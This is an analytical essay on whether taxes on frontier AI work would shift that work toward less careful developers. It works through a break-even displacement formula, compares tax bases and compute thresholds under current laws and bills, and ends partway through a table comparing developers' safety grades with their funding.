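# Whether AI risk taxes shift frontier work toward less cautious developers

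## What an AI risk tax is and how it could raise or lower risk

An AI risk tax is a tax on the riskiest research and training in advanced artificial intelligence, meant to make companies do less of it or do it later. Economists have long recommended similar taxes on pollution, and some people worried about AI want to use them to slow its development without banning it.

Whether an AI risk tax makes the world safer depends on which developers it slows down. Developers differ in how much they spend on testing, security and oversight, so the same amount of work creates more danger at some companies than at others. If the tax mostly slows the careful developers, others may take on the customers, staff and chips they give up, and total risk could rise even as the total amount of work shrinks. Risk would fall proportionally more than the total amount of work if the tax mostly slows the careless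 ones.

### Corrective taxes

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when part of the cost of an activity falls on outsiders. The price of a bottle of whisky, for example, covers the grain, the distillery and the shop, but not the ambulance crew or the harm to people hit by drunk drivers. Suppose those outside costs average $4 a bottle. Someone who values the bottle at $1 more than its price buys it, and society ends up $3 worse off. With a $4 tax, that person doesn't buy it, while someone who values it at $10 more than the original price still does and pays for the harm. This is called a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax. It works by raising the price, so it works even if the government spends the money on something other than ambulances.

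A corrective tax on whisky can also backfire. Some drinkers will buy from a neighbor with an unlicensed still, who pays no tax and may sell something poisonous. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of the subject, that switching away from a taxed activity helps only if it lowers total harm, rather than just moving the harm outside the tax base (what the government taxes).

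Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from AI among the harms that market prices leave out. Companies keep the gains from frontier work, which is the research and training that produce models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Everyone else, including future generations, shares the risk that people lose control of such a model or use it to build a weapon. An AI risk tax would charge developers for that risk.

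Ideally, an AI risk tax would charge each developer for the danger it creates. Careful developers would owe less than careless ones, so any work that moved between them would tend to move toward the careful ones. But no tax authority can measure each developer's danger, so it has to tax something it can count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity use at data centers, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations as candidates. Under a flat tax on computing operations, careful and careless developers would pay the same rate, and developers beyond the government's reach would pay nothing.

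The information problem remains whatever the tax base. Using a formal model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) found that corrective taxes do not achieve the best outcome because people hold different beliefs about AI's risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They prefer a rule under which the regulator decides whether a system needs a trial period before release.

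### No government charges one yet

As of early December 2026, no government appears to charge an AI risk tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers options for local, state and federal governments in the United States, from water fees to robot taxes, and none of the 34 would use danger as its tax base. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) sorts federal ideas by aim, and the ones directed at AI's own harms deal with lost jobs, the use of AI and energy consumption. The picture looks similar outside the United States. *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes governments that want to make up for displaced labor but struggle to define what they would tax.

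The taxes that politicians have approved or proposed so far fit this pattern. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A bill in Congress would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, but Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents it as protection against mass unemployment. In November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026). That tax would be based on location rather than risk.

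The closest thing to a risk tax in public debate is a tax on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models. ITIF, a think tank, opposes the idea in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) but acknowledges that some supporters want the tax to slow AI's rise as well as raise money. Nobody has tried such a tax yet, so the debate over which developers would slow down is about an untested policy.

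### The displacement claim and the screening claim

People who expect the tax to backfire argue that governments can most easily tax large, registered companies with audited accounts and domestic data centers, and that these are also the companies with safety teams, outside testers and reputations to lose. They also argue that taxing these companies does not reduce demand for frontier AI. Investors still look for somewhere to put their money, engineers still want to work on the best systems, and other buyers take the chips that a taxed company declines to buy. Those buyers may be startups below the tax's threshold (the size under which no tax is due), foreign firms, or groups building open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

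Two parts of this argument already appear in the literature on AI taxes. Faivre and Cen warn that firms could move data centers, model training and reported profits to places with lower taxes, and that they will restructure to stay just below a cutoff. Critics of token taxes say that taxing American providers amounts to subsidizing foreign ones, because business customers would send their requests abroad, according to objections collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. This second objection concerns the use of finished models, so it applies to frontier work only to the extent that income from users pays for the next round of training.

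Displacement is most worrying when the harm is permanent. Faivre and Cen point out that nobody can undo the unrestricted release of a frontier model without safeguards. If a tax delays a company that would have kept such a model behind its own controls, and a less careful developer then publishes an equivalent, nobody can manage a risk that the first company could have contained.

The screening claim instead rests on the large amount of capital a developer must spend to train a frontier model before it earns anything. A tax adds to that bill. Leading developers can pay it, so the first work to disappear is that of entrants that could only just finance their training runs.

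The entrants with the least money may also have the least reason to be careful. A firm with $50 million in assets that could cause $50 billion of damage can lose at most a thousandth of the harm, so the threat of lawsuits hardly affects how it behaves. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. A tax still affects it, because the firm must pay before any disaster and whether or not one happens. On this argument, the first developers to drop out are those that the law was already failing to restrain. Their departure also leaves fewer rivals close behind the leaders, so the leaders can take more time.

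Wealth alone does not make a developer careful, which complicates the inference that poorer developers are less careful. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the judgment-proof problem leads even frontier AI firms to spend too little on safety. A large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, so the problem affects rich and poor developers to different degrees.

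Both claims can be true of the same tax because they mostly concern different developers. Displacement requires less careful developers that the tax does not reach or that can afford it, while screening requires less careful developers that owe the tax and cannot afford it. The tax's overall effect on risk depends on how the two effects add up.

### The break-even displacement rate

Careful developers create risk hC per unit of frontier work, and less careful developers create risk hL per unit. A unit can be any fixed amount, such as one month of training on 10,000 advanced chips. By definition, less careful developers create more risk per unit, so hL is larger than hC.

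Suppose the tax leads careful developers to give up X units that they would otherwise have done. That removes X·hC of risk. Less careful developers then take up a share d of the abandoned work. This share is the displacement rate, and economists call the movement leakage. The d·X units that reappear each carry the higher risk, so they add d·X·hL. Putting the two together:

change in risk = X(d·hL − hC)

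Risk rises only if the bracket is positive, which means only if d is greater than hC/hL. That ratio is the break-even displacement rate.

If less careful developers create three times as much risk per unit as careful ones, the break-even rate is one third. For example, if careful developers give up 90 units and hC is 1, the tax removes 90 points of risk. If 30 of those units reappear at less careful developers, they add 3 points each, or 90 points, and total risk is unchanged. If 45 units reappear, they add 135 points, so risk is 45 points higher than before, even though the world is doing 45 fewer units of frontier work. A tax can therefore slow AI without making it safer, and total training or total spending would not show this.

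The break-even condition does not depend on X. A heavier tax that pushes out a larger amount of careful work makes the gain or loss bigger, but does not turn one into the other unless it also changes d.

The calculation so far gives the screening claim no weight. To include it, let the tax also cut the less careful developers' own work by Y units. This removes a further Y·hL of risk:

change in risk = X(d·hL − hC) − Y·hL

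Setting this to zero and dividing by X·hL gives a new break-even rate of hC/hL + Y/X. In the example, if less careful developers drop 18 units of their own, Y is a fifth of X and the break-even rate rises from 33% to about 53%. The tax then does net harm only if more than 48 of the 90 abandoned units reappear.

| Risk per unit at less careful developers, relative to careful ones | Break-even rate if the tax does not cut their own work | Break-even rate if it cuts their own work by a fifth of X |
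|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 87% |
| 2 times | 50% | 70% |
| 3 times | 33% | 53% |
| 5 times | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 10% | 30% |

The right-hand column is 20 points higher however large the gap in care. Those 20 points matter most at the bottom of the table, where they triple the break-even rate. So someone who thinks that the less careful developers are far more dangerous has the most reason to worry about displacement, and also the most reason to want a tax that those developers pay. If the tax falls heavily enough on them, that worry goes away. With a threefold gap in risk, the break-even rate reaches 100% once Y is two thirds of X, so risk could rise only if less careful developers took up more work than the careful ones gave up.

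If d is estimated from statistics on less careful developers, the result would reflect only their net growth, which is the work they pick up minus the work they drop. In the example at break-even, that is 48 minus 18, or 30 units, a third of the 90. An estimate based on net growth already includes the screening effect, so it should be compared with hC/hL alone. Adding Y/X as well would count that effect twice and make the tax look safer than it is.

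To set the ideal tax rate, an authority would need to know the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe, both of which Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. Calculating the break-even rate requires only the ratio of risk between two kinds of developer. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about the chance of disaster can still agree that one laboratory is about twice as dangerous as another. However, they may well disagree about that too, and there is no settled way to measure the ratio.

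### Where the calculation can mislead

The formula assumes that risk grows in proportion to the amount of work. As a matter of probability, this introduces little error. Ten units of work that each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe give a total chance of 9.6%, close to the 10% that simple addition gives. The bigger problem is that some units of frontier work may add more risk than others. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI by taxing training data, argued that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that follow it. If that is right, a tax's effect on risk depends a good deal on whether the work it removes or displaces is at the very front.

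A second weakness is that hC and hL may change under the tax. Even a small change can outweigh the other effects, because it applies to all the work that continues, while displacement involves only the work at the margin. Suppose that the careful developers in the example did 990 units before the tax and do 900 after it. If the tax reduces their safety budgets and the risk per unit rises by 10%, the remaining 900 units carry 90 extra points of risk. That cancels the benefit of the 90 units they gave up, even if no work is displaced. A 10% fall in risk per unit would instead double the benefit. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel hopes for this sort of effect from tax credits for safety research.

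Sorting developers into two groups also omits some detail. Work that moves from one careful developer to another does not count toward X, because it stays within the careful group. hL is the risk at the developers that pick up the displaced work, which could be well above or below the average for all developers outside the careful group. If a rival that picks up the work is nearly as careful as the taxed leader, the break-even rate is close to 100%.

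Finally, the formula leaves out how the government spends the tax revenue. Faivre and Cen argue that revenue from AI taxes could pay for audits, monitoring and enforcement, which might lower the risk per unit at every developer the government can inspect. Inspectors mostly couldn't reach developers abroad, who also escape the tax.

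## Which developers pay under each kind of tax

Which developers slow down under a tax depends first on which of them owe it. That depends heavily on the tax base, because developers make and spend money in very different ways. A company with billions in sales and no profit owes a great deal under a revenue tax and nothing under a profit tax. A group that trains a large model and gives it away owes nothing under either, but would owe a tax on computing.

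The table compares four kinds of developer, before any of them tries to avoid the tax.

| Tax base | Loss-making company with large sales | Open-weight developer without sales | Lab owned by a profitable parent | Foreign developer that trains abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Nothing | Nothing | Parent pays, after deducting the lab's costs | Nothing on profits it earns abroad |
| Revenue | Pays | Nothing | Pays on sales that count as AI | Pays only if the tax covers imports |
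| Tokens sold | Pays | Nothing | Pays on outside sales only | Pays only if the tax covers imports |
| Compute used in training | Pays | Pays | Pays, unless the tax covers only rented compute | Nothing |
| Chips or data centers | Pays through higher rent | Pays through higher rent | Pays directly if the parent owns them | Nothing |
| Assessed risk | Depends on its rating | Depends on its rating | Depends on its rating | Pays only if it wants access to the market |

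### Profit

Most companies whose main business is frontier AI pay nothing under a profit tax. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Startups that have raised money but sold little are in the same position.

The companies with large profits are mostly the ones that fund or supply the labs, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Even they pay much less than the 21% federal rate. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon.

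Under a profit tax, a lab's training costs can lower its parent company's tax bill if the parent is profitable. Google DeepMind's expenses reduce Alphabet's taxable profit, so each $100 million deducted can save Alphabet up to $21 million. An independent startup with the same expenses but no profit has to carry the loss forward, and can use it only if it later becomes profitable. Raising the corporate tax rate would make the parent's deduction more valuable, but it would also leave the parent with less money to spend.

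Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits as one response to the dangers of very large models, because these taxes fall on the big firms that gain the most. They acknowledge that such taxes don't put a price on any particular harm. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. The Cato Institute (2026) prefers profit taxes to revenue taxes because profit taxes distort business decisions less.

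A tax that doesn't make developers cut back is well suited to raising money but not to slowing frontier work. If careful developers give up no work, less careful ones have none to take over, but risk doesn't fall either.

A tax on AI profits alone would also need a way to separate them from a company's other profits. Faivre and Cen mention special reporting rules, or a requirement that companies put their AI work in a separate subsidiary. A parent company could then have that subsidiary sell its models cheaply to the rest of the group, so that the profit shows up there instead.

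### Revenue

A developer can owe tax on its revenue while owing none on its profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. A 1% revenue tax would have cost Anthropic $170 million and increased its loss by 30%, to $737 million, while a tax on operating profit would have cost it nothing. An open-weight developer without sales would have paid nothing under either tax, however large a model it was training.

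Anthropic could raise its prices to pass part of the $170 million tax on to customers instead of taking it all from its training budget. This is easier if its rivals owe the same tax. If a rival owes nothing, Anthropic has to choose between absorbing the cost and losing customers, so when a revenue tax doesn't cover every company, those that pay it bear more of the cost themselves.

The simplest way to avoid a revenue tax is to earn the money from something that doesn't count as AI. Alphabet can put a model in its search engine and collect the revenue as advertising. A cloud company can give a model away and charge for the servers that run it. Independent labs have fewer other products through which to earn this revenue, so a narrow definition of AI revenue would favor labs with large parent companies too.

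Revenue also lags behind frontier work. A startup can train for two or three years on investors' money before it has a product, and it owes no revenue tax until then. The screening claim (that a tax stops the poorest entrants first) therefore has little support in the case of a revenue tax. The tax lowers the profits a startup's investors can expect later, but it doesn't raise the cost of the first training run.

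### Tokens

A token tax charges for the use of finished models. Faivre and Cen point out that the tax misses the training that produced those models and may push companies toward computing that bypasses metered access. A company that uses its own model in-house to help build the next one sells no tokens in doing so.

A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as token prices fall. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief put the recent decline at roughly 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is 10 cents, the tax is 1% of the price. After a year of that decline, the tokens would cost 5 cents and the tax would be twice the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem.

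A charge per request has a different problem, which Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* when GPT-4 was the leading model. If every request is taxed the same amount, customers want fewer and more valuable requests. This rewards developers for training the most powerful model they can, which a risk tax should discourage.

### The Casar bill

Under Representative Casar's bill, a company would calculate one tax on its revenue and another on its tokens, then pay the higher one. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 3% of revenue and 2% of the value of tokens. In a New York Times interview reposted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the double test would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing what they call a token.

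The bill's starting tax rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and would rise when it goes above that. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

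If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue counted, the 3% rate would have cost it $510 million and nearly doubled its operating loss.

The effect of the token test is less clear because descriptions of it differ. Casar's announcement describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell. Their value should be close to the revenue from selling them, so 3% of revenue would nearly always exceed 2% of token value. PRIA's summary instead refers to tokens processed, at fair market value. Under that wording, a company with $100 million in AI revenue that processed $400 million worth of tokens, mostly for free users or its own staff, would owe $8 million rather than $3 million. The token test would then cover free chatbots and in-house use, which an ordinary revenue tax misses.

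For open-weight models, the company deploying the model would pay the tax, and only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Suppose an American bank downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to replace call-center staff. The bank owes tax, but the Chinese developer owes nothing and loses no sales, since it was giving the model away. Someone who uses the same model for frontier research without cutting jobs also owes nothing. The bill therefore taxes some uses of open-weight models but puts almost no direct pressure on their developers.

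The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is a long way from becoming law. Congress's record shows that it was referred to two House committees in August.

### Foreign sellers

Whether a token tax favors foreign providers, as critics fear, depends on its design. Faivre and Cen note that many governments outside the United States already tax digital and cloud services based on the customer's location and have the seller collect the tax at checkout. A token or revenue tax of that kind would apply equally to American and foreign companies selling to a customer in Ohio.

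A tax on American sales wouldn't cover a foreign developer's sales in the rest of the world, or a model that Americans download for free. A developer with a large home market could owe the tax on only a small part of its revenue. The tax would remove its price advantage in the United States but do little to slow its training.

### Compute used in training

Every frontier developer needs compute, including those with no customers. A developer that spends $200 million on training would owe $20 million under a 10% compute tax, whether it sells the model, publishes it or abandons it. The tax would also be due before the model earns any income. Of the tax bases a government could measure today, compute is probably the one for which the screening claim is most likely to hold.

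Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs because he thought the greatest danger comes from scaling them up, and because authorities could find large runs more easily than they could find every computer running a model. He wanted the tax to rise faster than the size of the run, which would concentrate it on the developers with the largest runs. For example, if the tax rose with the square of the compute, a run ten times as large would be taxed a hundred times as much.

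A tax on purchases of computing time would fall on developers that rent compute and spare companies that own their data centers, mostly the richest ones. Alphabet and Meta own theirs. Anthropic rents much of its compute, and it blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for most of its third-quarter loss. Faivre and Cen warn that a company can avoid such a tax by building its own data center. Taxing in-house use as well closes this gap, but an owner doesn't pay itself a market price, so the tax has to be a fixed amount per chip-hour or per operation rather than a percentage of what the developer pays.

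A developer can also train a model abroad and bring it back as a set of files. ITIF expects a compute tax to drive investment out of the country. Senator Mike Rounds has made the same argument about AI taxes in general, telling Roll Call that if you tax AI, "it goes elsewhere" (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). The government could tax its own companies' training wherever it takes place, so that they couldn't avoid the tax by moving a data center, but foreign companies training abroad would still owe nothing.

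Developers can reduce the tax by training more efficiently. Gordon and Patel consider this a weakness because it shrinks the tax base. For safety, it's at best neutral, because a developer that trains the same model with half the operations halves its tax bill while the model is just as dangerous.

### Chips and data centers

The owner of chips or data centers pays the tax on them, then tries to recover the cost from the developers that rent the equipment. Like a compute tax, this affects open-weight developers without sales, as long as they rent in the taxing country. It also affects foreign developers that rent there.

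The main difficulty with taxing data center electricity is that data centers are used for much more than training frontier models. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She estimates that it would raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*), which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours.

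A training run that uses 100 megawatts for 90 days consumes 216 million kilowatt-hours, around 0.1% of that total, and the tax on it is about $2.2 million. If each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs around $310 million, so the tax adds 0.7%. A tax of this size seems unlikely to make any serious frontier developer quit or move.

Senator Ron Wyden's plan would instead tax operators' gross receipts from data centers in the United States and end some tax breaks for new data centers, according to a Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper. Both Wyden and Senator Mark Warner want to stop companies from deducting the full cost of data center equipment immediately. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's version would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce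 long-run economic growth by less than 0.05%. They add that neither proposal covers data centers abroad, which could drive investment overseas. These claims are compatible because a small loss to the whole economy could still be a large change for data centers.

A tax on chip sales is easier to collect, because there are far fewer chip makers and importers than AI users. Mowshowitz added that the tax would also help governments track the hardware. But a one-time sales tax doesn't affect anyone who already has enough chips, so it favors incumbents over entrants, whether or not the incumbents are more careful. Developers abroad avoid the tax unless the taxing country also taxes chip exports.

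### Assessed risk

Only a tax on assessed risk would directly distinguish careful developers from careless ones with the same sales and the same chips. It would require an assessor to rate each developer.

The closest practical version in Faivre and Cen's survey is a tax discount for systems that do well on specified safety tests. They worry that companies would pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Preparing for tests also takes staff and money, so a large company might get a better rating than an equally safe startup.

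The assessor needs the developer's cooperation to test a model, at least until the model is released. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can test it, but by then a tax can no longer prevent the release. A foreign developer has a reason to cooperate only if it wants to sell or release its models in the taxing country. The government could charge unrated developers the highest rate, which would give companies within its reach a strong reason to seek a rating but would not affect the others.

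### What the 2026 proposals are for

Casar wants to fund public employment, Wyden wants to help workers and communities that AI disrupts, and Salinas would spend the revenue from her electricity tax on purposes such as affordable housing and public lands. None of their tax rates depends on how dangerous an AI system is. Under Casar's bill, a developer could build an extremely dangerous system and still owe the lowest rate if unemployment is low.

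Senator Bernie Sanders's bill comes closer to targeting frontier developers. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Osmonbekov, and give Americans a share of those companies. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* gives a threshold of $200 million in gross receipts from AI. The bill counts developing or selling a model as an AI service only if training the model used more than a set amount of compute, which the Commerce secretary would update each year. Despite that test, the bill's purpose is to share AI's wealth. The companies would pay in stock, so even one without profits could afford the tax, and none would have to take cash out of its training budget. Paying in stock could make future investors more reluctant, however.

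Many of Ramzanali's 34 tax options fall on someone other than a model developer. Ten apply to data centers, two to chips, three to data and ten to AI companies and products. The other nine fall on employers that automate work, or on businesses, investors and wealthy people generally. None specifically taxes training runs. The nearest are taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment and data. Of these, only the data tax would fall directly on model developers, so it could apply to an open-weight developer that has no sales.

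Economists concerned with efficiency have a reason not to tax training. Brookings' *The future of tax policy* (2026), by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends distinguishing final AI services from productive capital investments. On that view, a government should be more willing to tax a chatbot subscription than the compute used to build a better model. That makes sense if the goal is to raise revenue with little loss of growth. A risk tax has nearly the opposite goal, because it is meant to slow that investment.

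### Thresholds in existing rules

Many AI rules apply only to models above a certain size, usually measured by the total number of computing operations used in training. Lawmakers could use the same thresholds for a tax. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which New York amended to match the California law, set the threshold at 10²⁶ and add a revenue test for their strictest duties.

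| Rule or bill | Compute threshold | Other threshold | Which tests must a developer meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None for revenue; regulators can add models below the line | Compute, or a decision by regulators |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | Both, for the strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | Both, for the strictest duties |
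| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a federal bill | 10²⁶ operations | 10 million monthly users or downloads, or significant risks | Any one |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's compute threshold, costs about $140 million, while a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. These estimates assume $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, an older but still common AI chip that performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that speed, the larger run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Newer chips make both runs cheaper. A tax with the EU's threshold would apply to many well-funded startups, a lot of which would be exempt under California's.

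Whether a developer must meet one test or both matters even more. Suppose an open-weight developer without sales trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It is far above the EU's compute threshold, but it would owe nothing under a tax that copied the two-part test in California and New York, because it has no revenue. It might also owe nothing under a tax modeled on the federal bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, which exempts fully open-source models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird and the text published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer. That exemption may be reasonable for a transparency rule, since an open-source developer has already disclosed a lot, but in a risk tax it would leave out models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

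The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever it was trained. A government could tax foreign developers on a similar basis, by making the tax due when a developer releases or sells a large model in its territory. The developer could still avoid the tax by staying out of that market.

A threshold also gives companies an incentive to stay just below it, and that incentive is stronger if companies above it pay on all their revenue rather than only the part above the threshold. With a 1% revenue tax and a $500 million threshold, a company with $499 million in revenue owes nothing under either design. If the tax covers all revenue, a company with $501 million owes $5.01 million, so its last $2 million in sales adds more in tax than in revenue. If the tax covers only revenue above the threshold, that company owes $10,000 and has little reason to stay below it.

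### How developers could stay below a threshold

A developer might avoid a tax by splitting into separate companies. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on AI firms to encourage some of them to break up into specialized businesses. One business could train models without selling them, while another sells access without training any. California's law makes this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), and Casar's bill covers some transactions between related companies. Neither would necessarily cover two separately owned companies linked by a long-term contract.

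Developers could also split training between companies. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and an independent partner adds another 6 × 10²⁵, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each company has used less than 10²⁶. Whether this avoids the tax depends on how the law counts compute. California counts later fine-tuning and other major changes toward a model's total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A tax that copied the European approach would leave smaller modifications untaxed.

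Developers have an especially strong incentive to split training runs if the tax rises faster than compute. Under a tax like Mowshowitz's, which is proportional to the square of the compute, a developer would owe half as much in total for two separate half-size runs as for one large run. The two smaller models may be less capable than one large model, so some of this avoidance would reduce risk as intended.

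A drawback of more efficient training is that it can keep a large model below a compute threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law firm's analysis of these thresholds, explains that a model's design and training method can greatly change the number of operations needed for training. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was around 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the EU threshold. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

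Efficiency gains also spread to other developers. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California's working group on frontier AI that better algorithms could make compute thresholds obsolete. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A tax with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply to the first developer to build that model but exempt those that match it two years later. A developer can save even more compute by training a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation). Annual updates like those in the Sanders bill could account for some of these gains if officials know how fast training is improving.

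Developers can also shift compute from training to use, by letting a smaller model work longer on each question or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this extra compute. Each question adds to the cost, so this is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A lab that uses its model only for its own research can afford it much more easily, which is worrying because such a lab may be doing frontier work without selling anything.

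There seems to be no documented case so far of a developer keeping a model below a legal threshold to escape a rule. DeepSeek-V3 came out before the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, and limited access to advanced chips already gave DeepSeek a reason to use less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but attributed the reduction to better returns from the later stages of training.

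This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders would struggle to notice models clustering just below a threshold. Crossing one of today's thresholds also mostly brings testing, reporting and security duties, which a large company can often meet with its existing staff. By contrast, a 10% tax on the full cost of a training run at California's compute threshold would add around $14 million as soon as a developer crossed it.

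## Whether the developers a tax pushes out are the least careful

Some developers that owe an AI risk tax will pay it and continue frontier work, while others will quit. According to the screening claim, those that quit will mostly be careless. Whether this is true depends on what makes a developer quit and whether that is more common among careless developers.

### When a developer quits

A developer gives up a training run if it no longer expects the run to pay, or if it can't raise the money. Suppose it expects the run to be worth V, after allowing for the chance of failure. The run costs C for computing and staff and S for safety work, and the tax adds T. K is the cash the developer can raise before the model earns anything. It quits if either of these is negative:

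V − C − S − T

K − C − S − T

The largest tax a developer can bear is therefore the smaller of V and K, minus C and S. As the tax rises, the developers with the thinnest margins quit first. The condition doesn't include the harm a developer might do to other people, so care matters only through what it costs the developer and what it earns them.

The table shows four imaginary developers, each planning a run that needs $150 million of computing. A 10% compute tax would cost each $15 million. For simplicity, they have no other training costs. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

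| Developer | Expected value of the run | Computing | Safety work | Cash it can raise | Largest tax it can bear | Response to a tax of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with excellent prospects | 300 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 120 | Stays |
| Careless, short of cash | 170 | 150 | 5 | 165 | 10 | Quits |
| Careful, with ordinary prospects | 200 | 150 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 | Quits |
| Careless, with ordinary prospects | 200 | 150 | 5 | 1,000 | 45 | Stays |

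If there were only the top two developers, the screening claim would be right. The careless one would just break even after tax, but it would have to leave because it needs $170 million in cash and can raise only $165 million. Its departure would halve the work and, if careless developers create three times as much risk as careful ones, cut risk by three quarters.

The bottom two developers have the same prospects and the same cash, and differ only in what they spend on safety. The careful one spends $35 million more, so its margin is $10 million instead of $45 million, and it quits while the careless one stays. The amount of work again falls by half, but risk falls by only a quarter. Even that reduction disappears if the careless developer takes up more than a third of the abandoned work. The careless developer would quit only if the tax exceeded 30% of its computing bill, far above the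 rate at which the careful one quits.

Safety work can also bring in money. If business customers trusted the careful developer more and its run were worth $240 million instead of $200 million, it could bear a tax of $50 million and would outlast its careless rival. So care makes a developer easier for a tax to push out only when the care costs more than it earns. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of care. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably. They have less reason to pay for protecting a model's files against foreign spies, or for a three-month delay while the developer investigates a worrying test result. A delay may not appear in the accounts as a safety cost, since its main effect is to lower V when a rival releases first.

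The cash shortage in the example also affects only developers that could have paid for the run but can't pay for the run plus the 10% tax, which here means those that can raise at least $155 million but less than $170 million. Even they could train a model with less computing instead, and a cut of about 3% would bring the total bill down to $165 million. They have to quit only if a slightly smaller model would be worthless to them. A modest tax may therefore shrink poor developers' runs more often than it ends them.

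### Do money and care go together?

Poorer developers may be less careful, partly because they can afford fewer staff for testing and security. A newcomer may also have less to lose from an accident than a company with an established business. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Li in which incumbents profit from the status quo and so favor only innovations that improve on it. Entrants in the model have no such profits to protect, so they push for approval whenever it suits them, whatever the wider consequences. The oil industry offers a precedent, as small Texas producers with poor environmental records were especially likely to leave once the state tightened its financial requirements.

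Among today's AI developers, the link is much weaker. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven independent experts graded nine companies' safety practices on a scale from 0 to 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, describes a narrower test from the same month, of how well models resist misuse. FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models.

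The table compares both with each developer's funding. The funding figures come from company accounts and announcements of different dates, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Developer | Grade from the Future of Life Institute | Safeguards on the AI Security Leaderboard | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Held | $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but an operating loss |
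| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Held | Outside investors, including a $40 billion round announced in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Broken cheaply | Alphabet, which made $100 billion in profit in 2024 |
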